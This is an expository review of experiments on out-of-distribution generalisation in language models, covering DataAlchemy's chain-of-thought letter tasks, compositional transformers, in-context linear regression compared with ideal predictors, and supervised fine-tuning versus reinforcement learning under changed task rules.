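An experimenter has to know the training distribution to establish that a test is out-of-distribution. This is rarely possible for large language models, because developers usually keep the training data secret and a supposedly new puzzle may already be in it. A common precaution is to use only problems published after the model's training ended. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen point out in *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) that this still leaves no way to measure how far the new problems are from what the model has seen.

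Another solution is to train a model from scratch on examples that a program generates. The experimenter then knows every training example, and can withhold an operation or a combination of operations and be certain that it was absent from the training data. But the tasks are artificial and the models are mostly small. These experiments have also led to opposite conclusions about whether language models can combine what they have learned in new ways.

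### DataAlchemy

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, studied chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. Their environment, DataAlchemy, uses strings of letters and two main operations. F1 is ROT-13, which moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet and continues from A after Z. F2 moves the first letter to the end. Two operations in a row give four possible tasks, shown here for the string APPLE:

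| Task | After the first operation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| F1 F1 | NCCYR | APPLE |
| F1 F2 | NCCYR | CCYRN |
| F2 F1 | PPLEA | CCYRN |
| F2 F2 | PPLEA | PLEAP |

The model reads the string and the two instructions. It then writes the string after the first operation, the operation that remains, and the answer. Zhao and colleagues count an exact match only if the whole chain is right. They compared four conditions:

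| Condition | Example of training tasks | Example of test task | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | F1 F1 | F1 F1 | 100% |
| New composition | F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 0.01% |
| Partly new | F1 F1 | F1 F2 | 0% |
| Wholly new | F1 F1 | F2 F2 | 0% |

Exact match is already close to zero at the mildest shift, so it can't show whether larger shifts are worse. Edit distance, which measures how many changes would turn the output into the correct one, shows a gradual decline in performance. On a scale from 0 to 1, it rises from 0 to 0.13, 0.17 and 0.30 as the shift grows.

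Zhao and colleagues also scored the steps and the answers separately. When models trained on three of the four tasks were tested on the fourth, they always got the intermediate step right and almost never got the answer right. For example, a model trained on everything except F1 F1 performed the first ROT-13 correctly and then got the second operation wrong, apparently because F2 had always followed F1 in training. Even the 0.01% of answers that were correct seem to have been luck. Zhao and colleagues traced one set of them to strings like ANAN, for which both operations give NANA. Only 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings (0.006%) have this property, so a model that always performed the wrong second operation would score about as well as these models did.

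Models trained only on F1 F2 and tested on F2 F1 showed the reverse pattern, getting every answer right and every intermediate step wrong. They performed ROT-13 first, as in training, and the answer was still correct because the order of these two operations doesn't matter. The steps are a valid way of reaching the answer, and are wrong only because the task prescribed the other order, though Zhao and colleagues describe this as unfaithful reasoning. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell uses "faithful" for written reasoning that matches what happens inside the model. The DataAlchemy result isn't evidence of unfaithfulness in that sense, since the models may well have computed exactly what they wrote.

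Changes in length hurt performance just as much. Models trained on four-letter strings got every four-letter test right but none with two, three, five or six letters. They often added or dropped letters to match the length they had trained on. Models trained only on tasks with two operations likewise failed on tasks with one or three. Training on text of varied lengths helped, but padding every text to the same length did not.

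Zhao and colleagues created the format shift by inserting, deleting or replacing parts of the prompt. Accuracy fell as noise increased, and insertions lowered it the most. But some of these changes also alter the question. Deleting an F1 creates a different task, and it isn't obvious what ROT-13 should do to a meaningless symbol inserted among the letters.

The models generally soon recovered after a little supervised fine-tuning in which the new task made up about 0.015% of the data. Zhao and colleagues consider this a patch that extends the training distribution slightly. But so few examples cover only a tiny fraction of the possible strings, so the models must have applied what they learned from them to many others. This suggests they already had most of the skill and needed evidence about when to use it.

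Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained models on the same tasks, to check that the failures weren't specific to models trained from scratch. Meta's LLaMA3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B both scored 100% in-distribution. On new compositions they scored 8.52% and 0.01% respectively, and both scored zero on partly and wholly new tasks.

### What the training data leave open

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage", a reproduction of training patterns rather than logical inference. In any test of generalisation, a wrong answer counts against a learner only if the training data and the learner's prior knowledge together determine the right one. Whether the results support the paper's conclusion depends on whether its tests meet this requirement.

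The partly new and wholly new tasks don't meet this requirement. If a model has only ever seen F1, nothing in its training indicates whether F2 means "move the first letter to the end", "reverse the string" or something else. Any learner, including a person, would score zero given the same examples, apart from lucky guesses. Pretraining doesn't help, because "F2" is an arbitrary name. The zero scores confirm that the withheld information was missing, but they provide no evidence about reasoning.

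The same problem affects one of the tests with new letters, in which the models trained on A to M and were tested on N to Z. People know that these letters form an alphabet. A model trained from scratch receives them as unrelated symbols, so its training examples don't establish that ROT-13 turns N into A. (Zhao and colleagues also derive a total variation bound, but it is uninformative for training and test tasks that never overlap.)

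The new-composition test is fairer. The models had seen both operations in both positions, and most people would probably work out the fourth task from the other three. The failure is therefore real, but the training data had very little variation. Only one of the three training tasks (F1 F2, F2 F1 and F2 F2) starts with F1, and its second instruction is F2. The rule "do what each instruction says" fits the training data, but so does "after F1, always do F2". The two rules give different answers only on the withheld task, F1 F1.

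Zhao and colleagues later added a third operation, F3, which reverses the string. The order of F2 and F3 does matter, so a model can no longer reach the right answer by applying them in the wrong order. Exact match on new combinations was between 0% and 9%. However, each model still trained on only two operations, and in training one of them was still always followed by the same second instruction.

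An experimenter can look for this kind of ambiguity before training anything. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) defines pattern matching as swapping parts of an input that are functionally equivalent. The dataset's "coverage" is the set of test inputs that such swaps can handle, and an algorithm can calculate it for tasks with fixed-length sequences. Coverage depends on the data, not the model, and it excludes some inputs that researchers would ordinarily call in-distribution. A model that succeeds outside the coverage must be using something other than pattern matching. A less formal check is to look for a simple wrong rule that fits all the training examples. If there is one, failure on the test may show only that the model learned that rule.

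In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke raises different objections. He argues that following fixed instructions is computation, whereas reasoning involves choosing between approaches and abandoning those that fail. DataAlchemy's tasks offer no such choice. This seems right, and it limits what the results can show about models that try several approaches to a problem. Goedecke also considers a model with about 600,000 parameters too small to reason. This objection is weaker against the full set of experiments, which includes models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch as well as the two larger pretrained ones. Finally, he objects that the experiments include no comparison with people, which would have been especially useful because it would have shown which tasks nobody could solve.

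### More combinations in training

An earlier experiment used the same kinds of operation and had a very different result. In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from scratch on strings of six symbols. Each operation either replaced each symbol with another, as ROT-13 does, or reordered the string, as F2 does.

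In the main experiment, each task was a chain of five codes. Each position had its own four codes, plus an option to do nothing, which gives $5^5 = 3{,}125$ possible chains. When the training examples included the intermediate steps, models that had seen between 30 and 100 of these chains could perform nearly all of them almost perfectly. Training from scratch therefore doesn't prevent a model from learning to combine operations. In this design, unlike in DataAlchemy, each code appears alongside many others, so a rule such as "after this code, always do that one" soon fails.

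Models that trained on one code at a time, with the other positions doing nothing, didn't learn to combine codes. Models also did worse when codes appeared in positions they hadn't occupied in training, and adding 100 chains with codes in those positions to the training data helped only partly. The LSTM, an older type of network, failed even with the written steps.

Models that had to give the answer directly failed on new chains of codes even after training on 2,000 of the 3,125 possible chains. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to the transformer having to perform the whole chain in a single pass through its layers. The layer that applies the second code must therefore come after the layer that applies the first. To apply the same two codes in the other order, the model may need another copy of each in a different layer. If the model writes out its steps, it can reuse the same layers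 for every code.

Models that answered directly did succeed when each task combined one of 25 codes with one of 25 permutations. After training on 250 of the 625 pairs, they could solve the rest. DataAlchemy's F1 and F2 are also a code and a permutation, so the kind of operation can't explain why its models failed.

### Single steps and longer chains

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, give a theory of when written steps should help. They consider a model that has learned individual steps but has never seen the complete chain. Their main theorem bounds the model's expected loss on the final answer by the sum of its expected losses on the steps, multiplied by a factor that depends on how much text the model writes per step but not on the number of steps.

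In the proof, any chain that goes wrong has a first wrong step, which starts from a correct result. The probability of a wrong chain is therefore at most the sum of each step's probability of failing when it starts from a correct result. If each of nine steps fails in this way 1% of the time, at most 9% of the chains go wrong.

The theory's bound also includes a term for error due to limited training data, which is proportional to $\sqrt{T/n}$ when each of the $T$ steps has $n$ examples. This term grows slower than linearly in $T$ because the same model performs every step and learns from all the examples together.

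The theorem allows the full chain to be new, but it assumes that the training examples for each step resemble the situations in which the step occurs in that chain. If the steps themselves shift, Liang and colleagues add a term for the difference at each step. An operation that never occurs in training would make that term large, so the theory doesn't predict success on DataAlchemy's partly or wholly new tasks.

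They tested the theory on Atom-Task, which uses strings of six Greek letters and five operations: reverse the string, swap letters in fixed pairs, double every letter, remove consecutive duplicates, and move the first letter to the end. They fine-tuned the pretrained model Qwen3-4B rather than training a model from scratch. Each training set below contained about 5,000 steps in total, so the sets with longer chains had fewer examples.

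| Training chains | Writes steps? | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | Yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| 3 steps | Yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| 3 and 5 steps | Yes | 100.0% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| 1 step | No | 10.9% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 steps | No | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| 3 and 5 steps | No | 51.0% | 26.6% | 12.2% | 5.7% |

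A model trained on chains of at most three steps completed 79% of the nine-step chains correctly when it wrote out its steps, and 5% when it didn't. If it had made as many errors per step in long chains as in three-step ones, it would have got about 98% of the nine-step chains right, so the steps in long chains must be harder or less familiar. One likely reason is the doubling operation, which can make the strings in a long chain much longer than any in training. The theory covers this shift in the steps themselves only through its extra term.

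Liang and colleagues ran another experiment that is closer to DataAlchemy's new compositions. They removed one operation from all the multi-step training chains and kept it only in single-step examples. The model then had to use that operation in longer chains. Accuracy on nine-step chains was between 67% and 87%, depending on which operation was removed. The test chains weren't selected to contain the removed operation, but about 87% of the nine-step chains would include it if all operations were equally common.

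In the standard format, the model writes the current string and the list of remaining operations at every step. Removing this record reduced average accuracy from 85.4% to 67.6% on seven-step chains, but by only about one point on three-step chains. This supports the theory's requirement that each step should contain everything the next one needs. The size of the fall is uncertain because, for one of the five operations, accuracy without the record varied between runs with a standard deviation of 20 points.

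Because Qwen3-4B is pretrained, these results are out-of-distribution only relative to the fine-tuning data. The model had probably already learned to reverse strings and follow lists of instructions. The prompts also seem to have included a worked example, since the main scores for three-step training equal those of a separate test with one example. Without the example, accuracy on seven-step chains was still 82.5%. Pretraining, the worked example or the fuller record of remaining operations could explain why training on single steps worked fairly well here but not for Ramesh and colleagues.

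### Changed frequencies and unseen programs

In the program-synthesis experiment by Voigt and colleagues, the model has to find which operations to perform, whereas the letter tasks specify them. It receives 1,000 input-output pairs of numbers and must write a formula that maps each input to its output. The formulas contain up to six operators, including addition, division, sine and square root. Voigt and colleagues listed all of the roughly 7 million valid formulas and trained small transformers from scratch on samples of a million.

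This task largely meets the requirement that DataAlchemy did not meet. The model knows every symbol, and the number pairs show whether a formula works. Any formula that reproduces all of them counts as correct, even if it differs from the original. A systematic search could find such a formula, so failure to find one shows a limitation of the model.

Voigt and colleagues used two measures of the distance between formulas, one based on behaviour (the shape of a formula's curve) and one based on structure (how the formula is built from its parts). They then studied two types of shift. The first changes how often different formulas occur, while the set of possible formulas stays the same in training and at test. One sample covered the range of behaviours evenly, another covered the range of structures evenly, and a "diverse" one covered both. The table gives the share of problems that a model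 solves in a single attempt.

| Training sample | Diverse test | Behaviour test | Structure test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |
| Behaviour | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Structure | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |

Voigt and colleagues conclude that diverse training is the most robust, because its score hardly changes between tests. However, their full table shows that the diverse model can score substantially lower than a model trained on the test distribution, a difference that Calderon and colleagues call the target drop. On the behaviour test, the diverse model scores only 0.4 points lower than on its own training distribution, but 11.6 points lower than the model trained on the behaviour test's distribution. Diverse training is still a sensible choice for somebody who doesn't know which formulas will be needed, since its lowest score is higher than the lowest scores of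 the other two models.

The second type of shift goes outside the training support. Voigt and colleagues trained models on the 80% of formulas closest to the centre of the range and tested them on the outer 20%. The pass rate stayed at 13.1% for unfamiliar behaviour but fell from 18.8% to 13.0% for unfamiliar structure. They report this 5.8-percentage-point drop as a fall of 30%, which is relative to the starting score. The model trained for behaviour lost about 20 points when only the frequencies changed, so leaving the support isn't always worse than staying inside it.

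Like the withheld driving scenarios, the outer formulas may be inherently harder or easier, so the fall for structure could overstate the effect of the shift, and the unchanged pass rate for behaviour could hide a loss. Voigt and colleagues can't check this because they didn't train a model on the outer formulas in this part of the study. They also didn't test chain of thought, so their results don't show whether written steps would help a model build unfamiliar formulas.

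### Reasons for the opposite verdicts

The models in both DataAlchemy and Atom-Task write down what remains to be done, so this can't explain why the two papers disagree. In DataAlchemy, after the first ROT-13 in F1 F1, the correct text contains the new string and the remaining F1. If F2 F1 was among the training tasks, the model has already seen many strings followed by a single remaining F1. The second step is then familiar if the model uses only this part of the text.

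An ordinary language model can look back at the original instructions. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model may fit its training data by relying on text outside the current step, a shortcut that fails when that text changes. A recursive model solves each step in a separate context, so it can't learn the shortcut. In DataAlchemy, the rule "the task began with F1, so finish with F2" would be such a shortcut. Hiding the original instructions after the first step should remove this shortcut and better test whether the models had learned the operations.

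The amount of fine-tuning may also matter. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their pretrained models for 24,000 updates of 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples, all from a handful of tasks. Liang and colleagues used about 5,000 examples, counting repeats, for the model trained on three-step chains. Their examples also covered more tasks, since five operations can form 125 chains of three. The longer training on fewer tasks could have taught LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B to ignore instructions that they would otherwise have followed. The two studies don't show how much of the difference this explains, because their tasks and models differ too.

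Written steps don't guarantee success on new questions, even when the training data contains all the necessary facts. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) used questions that combine two facts, such as where somebody's boss was born. Models that answered directly could handle new questions only if each fact had appeared in the same position in another two-part question. Models that used written steps sometimes succeeded beyond this, but the outcome varied between training runs without a clear pattern, so a single trained model is weak evidence about whether written steps allow this generalisation.

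Some apparently new combinations are also equivalent to ones the model has already seen. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) reports that models answering directly scored between 70% and 100% in some designs and close to zero in others. They did well where different chains of operations had the same effect, for instance because some operations did nothing. In DataAlchemy, F1 F2 and F2 F1 are the same function. In a variant of the experiment by Ramesh and colleagues that allowed the same codes in every position, the 3,125 chains computed only 1,365 distinct functions. Counting distinct functions instead of distinct instructions would show how many of the test tasks a model had in effect already practised.

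## Measuring in-context adaptation against the best possible predictor

In the letter tasks, each test needed a separate argument about whether any learner could have found the right answer. For some synthetic tasks, an experimenter can instead calculate the lowest average error that any method could reach from the same prompt. A model whose error is well above this minimum has failed to use information in the prompt. If its error equals the minimum, the error is due to the difficulty of the problem, and no other model would do better on average.

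The most common task of this kind is in-context linear regression, the earlier example of a shift between tasks. Each prompt ends with an input whose output the model has to predict, and all the outputs come from one hidden function:

$$y_i = w^\top x_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $w$ is the prompt's hidden coefficient, now a vector, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The experimenter chooses the distribution of the inputs and the distribution of $w$ (the prior), and can change either between training and test.

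Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) started this line of work in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* by training a transformer from scratch on noiseless linear functions of 20 numbers. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the transformer's error on new functions was 0.0006 after 40 examples. Least squares, the standard way to fit a linear function, makes no error after 20. The transformer can't have just recalled a similar function, because even the closest of the 32 million functions it saw in training would have given an error of about 0.2.

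In one of their tests, they made the last input perpendicular to all the example inputs, so the prompt contained no information about its output. The transformer's answers were close to zero, the best possible answer in that situation, but its error still rose to nearly 1. Without knowing the minimum possible error, a reader could mistake this result for a complete failure.

### Shifted inputs and shifted functions

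Garg and colleagues also multiplied either the inputs or $w$ by a constant after training. Both changes have the same effect on the outputs, since $(3w)^\top x = w^\top(3x)$, so any difference between the two results can't come from the outputs. The table gives the transformer's error after 40 examples. Least squares would make no error in any of these cases.

| Constant | $w$ multiplied | Inputs multiplied |
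|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, explain this pattern for a simplified transformer with one layer. When each input is a single number and prompts are long, the trained model estimates the slope $w$ by averaging $x_i y_i$ over the examples and dividing by $v$, the variance of the training inputs. Since $y_i = w x_i$, the average is $w$ times the average of $x_i^2$, and dividing by $v$ leaves $w$. This works for any slope, but if the test inputs are $c$ times larger, the average of $x_i^2$ is $c^2 v$ and the model's predictions are $c^2$ times too large. Least squares avoids this error because it divides by the average of $x_i^2$ in the prompt.

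The simplified model still failed when trained on prompts whose inputs had varying spreads. Larger, ordinary transformers performed better on shifted inputs, especially when trained on such prompts.

### An ideal predictor with the wrong prior

For squared error, the best prediction is an average over all the functions that could have produced the prompt, each weighted by its probability given the examples. If the entries of $w$ are independent and Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$, this average has an exact formula, known as ridge regression:

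$$\hat{w} = \Big(X^\top X + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2} I\Big)^{-1} X^\top y$$

The rows of $X$ are the example inputs, and $y$ lists their outputs. When each input is a single number, the formula becomes

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + \sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

The extra term in the denominator shrinks the estimate towards zero, especially when the noise is large or large slopes are rare under the prior.

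Suppose the noise variance is 1, every example input is 1, and the training slopes have variance 1. The ideal predictor for the training prior then estimates the slope by dividing the sum of the $n$ outputs by $n + 1$. At test, the slopes have variance 25. If the true slope is 5, this predictor's estimate averages 2.5 after one example and 4.5 after nine. The table gives the average squared error of the estimated slope.

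| Examples | Training slopes, training prior | Test slopes, training prior | Test slopes, test prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 6.50 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1.16 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 99 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.010 |

Without any examples, the shift raises the error from 1 to 25, and no method could avoid this. With one example, the error rises from 0.50 to 6.50, but a predictor with the right prior would have an error of only 0.96, so most of the rise comes from the wrong prior. After 99 examples, the prior hardly matters. The last column has the same role as TT in the target drop of Calderon and colleagues, but it doesn't require training a second model.

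A Gaussian prior gives every slope some probability, so enough examples outweigh it. This isn't true of a prior whose support excludes the true slope. If the training slopes are only −1 and 1 and the true slope is 3, the ideal predictor for the training prior settles on 1, and its squared error stays at 4 however long the prompt is.

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* classifies a shift in the functions as a special case of covariate shift, with the whole prompt as the input. This is right when there is no noise and the examples determine the function, because the correct answer to a prompt is then the same under any prior over functions. With few or noisy examples, the best answer depends on the prior, so the shift also partly changes the conditional distribution of answers given the prompt.

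### Better than the ideal for the training data

A transformer that minimised its training loss perfectly would match the ideal predictor for its training prior, including that predictor's failures outside the prior's support. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested whether real transformers do this. They drew a fixed set of functions from a Gaussian prior, trained transformers only on those, and tested them on new draws from the same prior. Each function took eight numbers as input, and each prompt had up to 16 examples.

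They compared the transformer with two predictors. The first is the best possible predictor for functions from the fixed training set, and it averages those functions, giving more weight to the ones that fit the examples. The second is ridge regression, which is the best possible predictor for new functions. With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer matched the first predictor and did badly on new functions. As the number of functions increased further, the transformer's predictions approached those of ridge regression much faster than the first predictor's did. The results changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 functions. Below it, more training data on the same functions brought the transformer closer to the first predictor, and above it, closer to ridge regression.

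With more than about 64 functions, the transformer did better on new functions than the ideal predictor for its training data, though its training loss was slightly higher. A comparison with "the ideal predictor" is ambiguous unless it specifies the prior.

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* varies where the training functions lie instead of how many there are. Each $w$ is a direction in ten dimensions, and training uses only directions within a chosen angle of a fixed one. Transformers trained on angles up to about 120° did well only on directions within the training range. Above that, they did about equally well on all directions, even those nearly opposite the fixed one. With noisy outputs, the threshold was about 135°. A 120° range leaves out only about 6% of all directions in ten dimensions, but the threshold was also near 120° in three dimensions, where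 that range leaves out a quarter. With short prompts, transformers trained on a narrow range beat least squares on functions from that range, because they had learned which functions were likely.

Garg and colleagues concluded that their transformer performed linear regression with some generality, but later work has qualified this conclusion. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) reports that transformers deviate from the ideal predictor when the functions shift, but deviate less if their training was more varied or the shift is milder. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025), a 12-layer transformer was much less reliable on unfamiliar outputs than gradient descent, a standard numerical method. The transformer had probably learned a procedure that works well near its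 training data instead of a general algorithm.

### A function that switches partway through

A function can also change within a prompt. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts of 30 examples in which one linear function replaces another at some point. Any predictor that doesn't know about the switch will make a large error just after it, so a jump in error doesn't necessarily mean the model adapts poorly.

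Dudley and colleagues trained transformers on prompts that switched somewhere between the 10th and 20th examples, and tested them on prompts that switched after the 12th. They used the signals that mark each example's position to give the models different amounts of information about the switch: none, the range of possible points, the exact point from the start, or the exact point only once it had passed. They then compared models with ideal predictors that had the same information:

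| Information | Ideal predictor |
|---|---|
| Exact switching point | Ridge regression on examples of the current function only |
| Exact point, where the new function is roughly the old one with its sign reversed | Ridge regression with a prior centred on the reversed old function |
| Range of possible points | Bayesian model averaging |

Bayesian model averaging makes a separate ridge prediction $m_k$ for each possible switching point $k$ and combines them as $\hat{y} = \sum_k \alpha_k m_k$. The weight $\alpha_k$ is the probability of that switching point given the examples so far.

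Every model's error jumped at the switch. With advance notice of the switch, the error rose to about the level of a prompt with no examples, which is the best possible when nothing is known about the new function. The other models kept predicting from the old function, and their errors were almost ten times higher. This seems too large for the set-up, because using the old function should only about double the squared error if both functions are independent draws from the same prior centred on zero. The model that received the switching point afterwards caught up one example later, while the two without an exact point needed several more examples.

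The models' errors, averaged over 5,000 test prompts, closely followed those of the matched ideal predictors. The model that had only the range therefore recovered more slowly more because it lacked information than because it adapted poorly. When the new function was roughly the reverse of the old one, the model with advance notice also matched its ideal predictor, so it must have used the old examples.

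However, all these models had trained on prompts with a switch, and the tested switching point was inside the training range. The function shifts within each prompt, but the prompts are close to the training distribution. As Dudley and colleagues acknowledge, the model given no information could also learn the range from its training data, which made it equivalent to the model that was given the range. The experiment shows that transformers can learn to handle switches like those in their training data. A switch after the 25th example, or a second switch in the same prompt, would test whether they can handle unfamiliar ones.

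Dudley and colleagues found the same pattern in sequences of 40 states where each state depends on the previous one. In *Learning to Adapt*, Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026) study functions that drift gradually and show that adding a gate that can reduce the influence of older examples lowers the error.

Dudley and colleagues also gave a pretrained forecasting model the timing of policy changes in Thai data on infectious diseases. This reduced its error by about 25% on the forecasts most affected by a change. Nobody can calculate the ideal forecast for a real epidemic, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error was avoidable.

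### Rotating the inputs by degrees

Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, shift the inputs but leave the distribution of functions unchanged. Each input is one of a few perpendicular vectors, called features. After training the model, they rotate the features by an adjustable angle and test it on prompts made from the rotated features. In the main setting, there is no noise and every feature appears among the prompt's examples. A method that copied the output of the example with the same input as the query would make no error at any angle, so all of the model's error is avoidable.

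Their one-layer transformer predicts a weighted average of the example outputs. The weight of example $i$ is proportional to $\exp(x_i^\top Q\, x_{query})$, where training sets the matrix $Q$ so that nearly all the weight goes to examples that match the query. For a rotated feature $u$, the score of a matching example is roughly

$$u^\top Q\, u \approx \sum_k \lambda_k (v_k^\top u)^2$$

where the $v_k$ are the training features and the $\lambda_k$ are learned strengths. If the rotation turns a feature towards a direction absent from training, the score varies with $\cos^2\theta$. It is lowest at 90° and recovers by 180°, where the feature points exactly the opposite way. The error should therefore peak at 90° and again at 270°.

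Small standard transformers showed this double peak for some directions of rotation, so a larger angle is not always a harder shift. For other directions, the error rose steadily from 0° to 180°. The direction matters even when the rotated features stay in the same space as the training features. If a rotated feature points along the average of the training features, the one-layer model gives every feature equal weight and does no better than guessing.

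Deng and colleagues then rotated part of the internal representation of BERT, an early language model that they had fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases. Both patterns appeared again, depending on which 256 of the 768 dimensions they rotated.

Natural text has no angle to adjust, so in a further test they used similarity to measure the size of the shift. They trained BERT on natural language inference using only fiction, then sorted other texts by the similarity of their embeddings (BERT-style numerical representations) to the average for fiction. For smaller shifts, they used four other genres from the same dataset. Error rose as similarity fell for government documents, telephone conversations and articles from the magazine Slate, but stayed within a narrow range for travel writing. For larger shifts, they used a separate dataset, SNLI, where error fell, rose and fell again as similarity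 decreased.

Deng and colleagues consider both results consistent with the rotation curves. The evidence is weak, because similarity to an average isn't an angle of rotation, and the less similar sentences may be harder or easier for any model. The test also uses BERT as an ordinary classifier, with no examples in a prompt, so it doesn't directly measure in-context learning. There is no ideal predictor for natural sentences, and the closest substitute would be a model trained on each group of texts. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on such groups, but used the resulting models to measure how much BERT had forgotten about fiction.

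## Comparing training methods under the same shift

Researchers can also use a controlled shift to compare two ways of training the same language model. They train one copy with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and another with reinforcement learning (RL), then test both on the same altered task. The two training runs usually also differ in their data, because SFT imitates example answers while RL rewards the model's own, and in how much computing they use. One copy may also learn the original task better. Since early 2025, researchers have disagreed about which method generalises better, largely because they control for different factors.

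### New rules for a card game and a navigation task

The dispute began with *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025), which changed the rules of two tasks after training. The experiments used Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which reads text and images. In the card game GeneralPoints, the model gets four playing cards and has to write a formula that uses each card's value once and equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in testing. In the navigation task V-IRL, the model follows walking directions through a real city. It chooses compass directions such as "northeast" in training and relative ones such as "slightly left" in testing. The prompt always states the current rule, so the model has all the information it needs.

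Both tasks have a text-only version and a version with images. In the image versions, Chu and colleagues also tested two visual shifts that left the rules unchanged, one from black suits to red suits and the other from New York streets to routes in nine cities around the world.

A first round of SFT taught the model the answer format. One copy of that model then continued with SFT on expert answers, while another switched to RL with the same estimated amount of compute. During RL, a program checked whether each answer was right and returned the result to the model, which could try again, up to five times per hand of cards.

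| Task | Shift | Shared start | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | New card values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images | New card values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | New direction words | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | New direction words | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards, images | Red suits | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation, images | New cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

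Under all six shifts, RL improved on the starting point and SFT fell below it. Chu and colleagues concluded that SFT tends to memorise its training data, while RL learns rules that transfer.

The changes vary a lot in size. With new card values, RL gained only about three points and still failed on 85% of hands. The test in new cities has 18 routes. The three scores in the last row correspond to 3, 14 and 2 of them, so SFT's drop there is a difference of one route. The clearest result is in text navigation, where SFT reduced the share of correct steps from 81% to 1%.

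The new card values also combine two shifts, a new rule and larger numbers. Every test hand contained at least one face card, so the model had to calculate with numbers above 10, which never occurred in training. A model could therefore interpret the new rule correctly and still fail at the arithmetic.

Another problem is that the test resembled RL training more than SFT training. During the test, the model could revise its answers after feedback. The RL copy had practised this, while the SFT copy had seen only single correct answers. RL's gain under the new card values grew with the number of attempts allowed per hand, from about half a point with one attempt to six points with ten. Chu and colleagues therefore also tried SFT on transcripts that included mistakes and feedback. The score under the new values still fell, and they concluded that memorisation comes from SFT itself and not from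 its data.

However, those transcripts made the attempts more varied, and Chu and colleagues don't mention varying the rule. If a king counts as 10 in every training example, "read the rule in the prompt" and "a king is always 10" fit the data equally well. DataAlchemy's new compositions had the same ambiguity.

In this experiment too, RL needed SFT first. Without an initial round of SFT, the model gave long, unstructured answers from which the checking program couldn't extract a result, and every RL run failed. RL also couldn't restore performance under the new rule when it started from a heavily over-trained SFT model.

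### New rules in the prompt, old rules in the scoring

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) repeated the text version of the card game with two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They also used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training prompts called the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the test prompts gave them other names, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, without changing the puzzle.

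SFT on bare answers failed again, with both models solving more than 90% of the original puzzles but none of those with renamed moves. Lin and colleagues then tracked how often the models' responses complied with the new instructions, whether or not the answers were correct. Compliance was high early in training and then fell quickly.

A score of zero on renamed moves could mean that the model can no longer solve the puzzle once the prompt changes, or that it solves the puzzle but answers in the old words. To separate these explanations, Lin and colleagues built a control in which the prompt states the new rules but the scoring keeps the old ones. If the prompt says that 1 means up, the program still accepts only "up". Each explanation predicts a different pair of scores:

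| State of the model | Score under the new rules | Score with new prompt and old scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Can solve the puzzle and follows the instruction | High | Low |
| Can solve the puzzle but ignores the instruction | Low | High |
| Can no longer solve the puzzle | Low | Low |

The card game test after SFT on bare answers used new rules that made all face cards count as 5 or as 7.

| Model and task | Original task | New rules | New prompt, old scoring |
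|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sokoban | 98% | 0% | 93% |
| Llama, Sokoban | 92% | 0% | 90% |
| Llama, cards | 71% | 0% | 68% |
| Qwen, cards | 61% | 23–25% | 1% |

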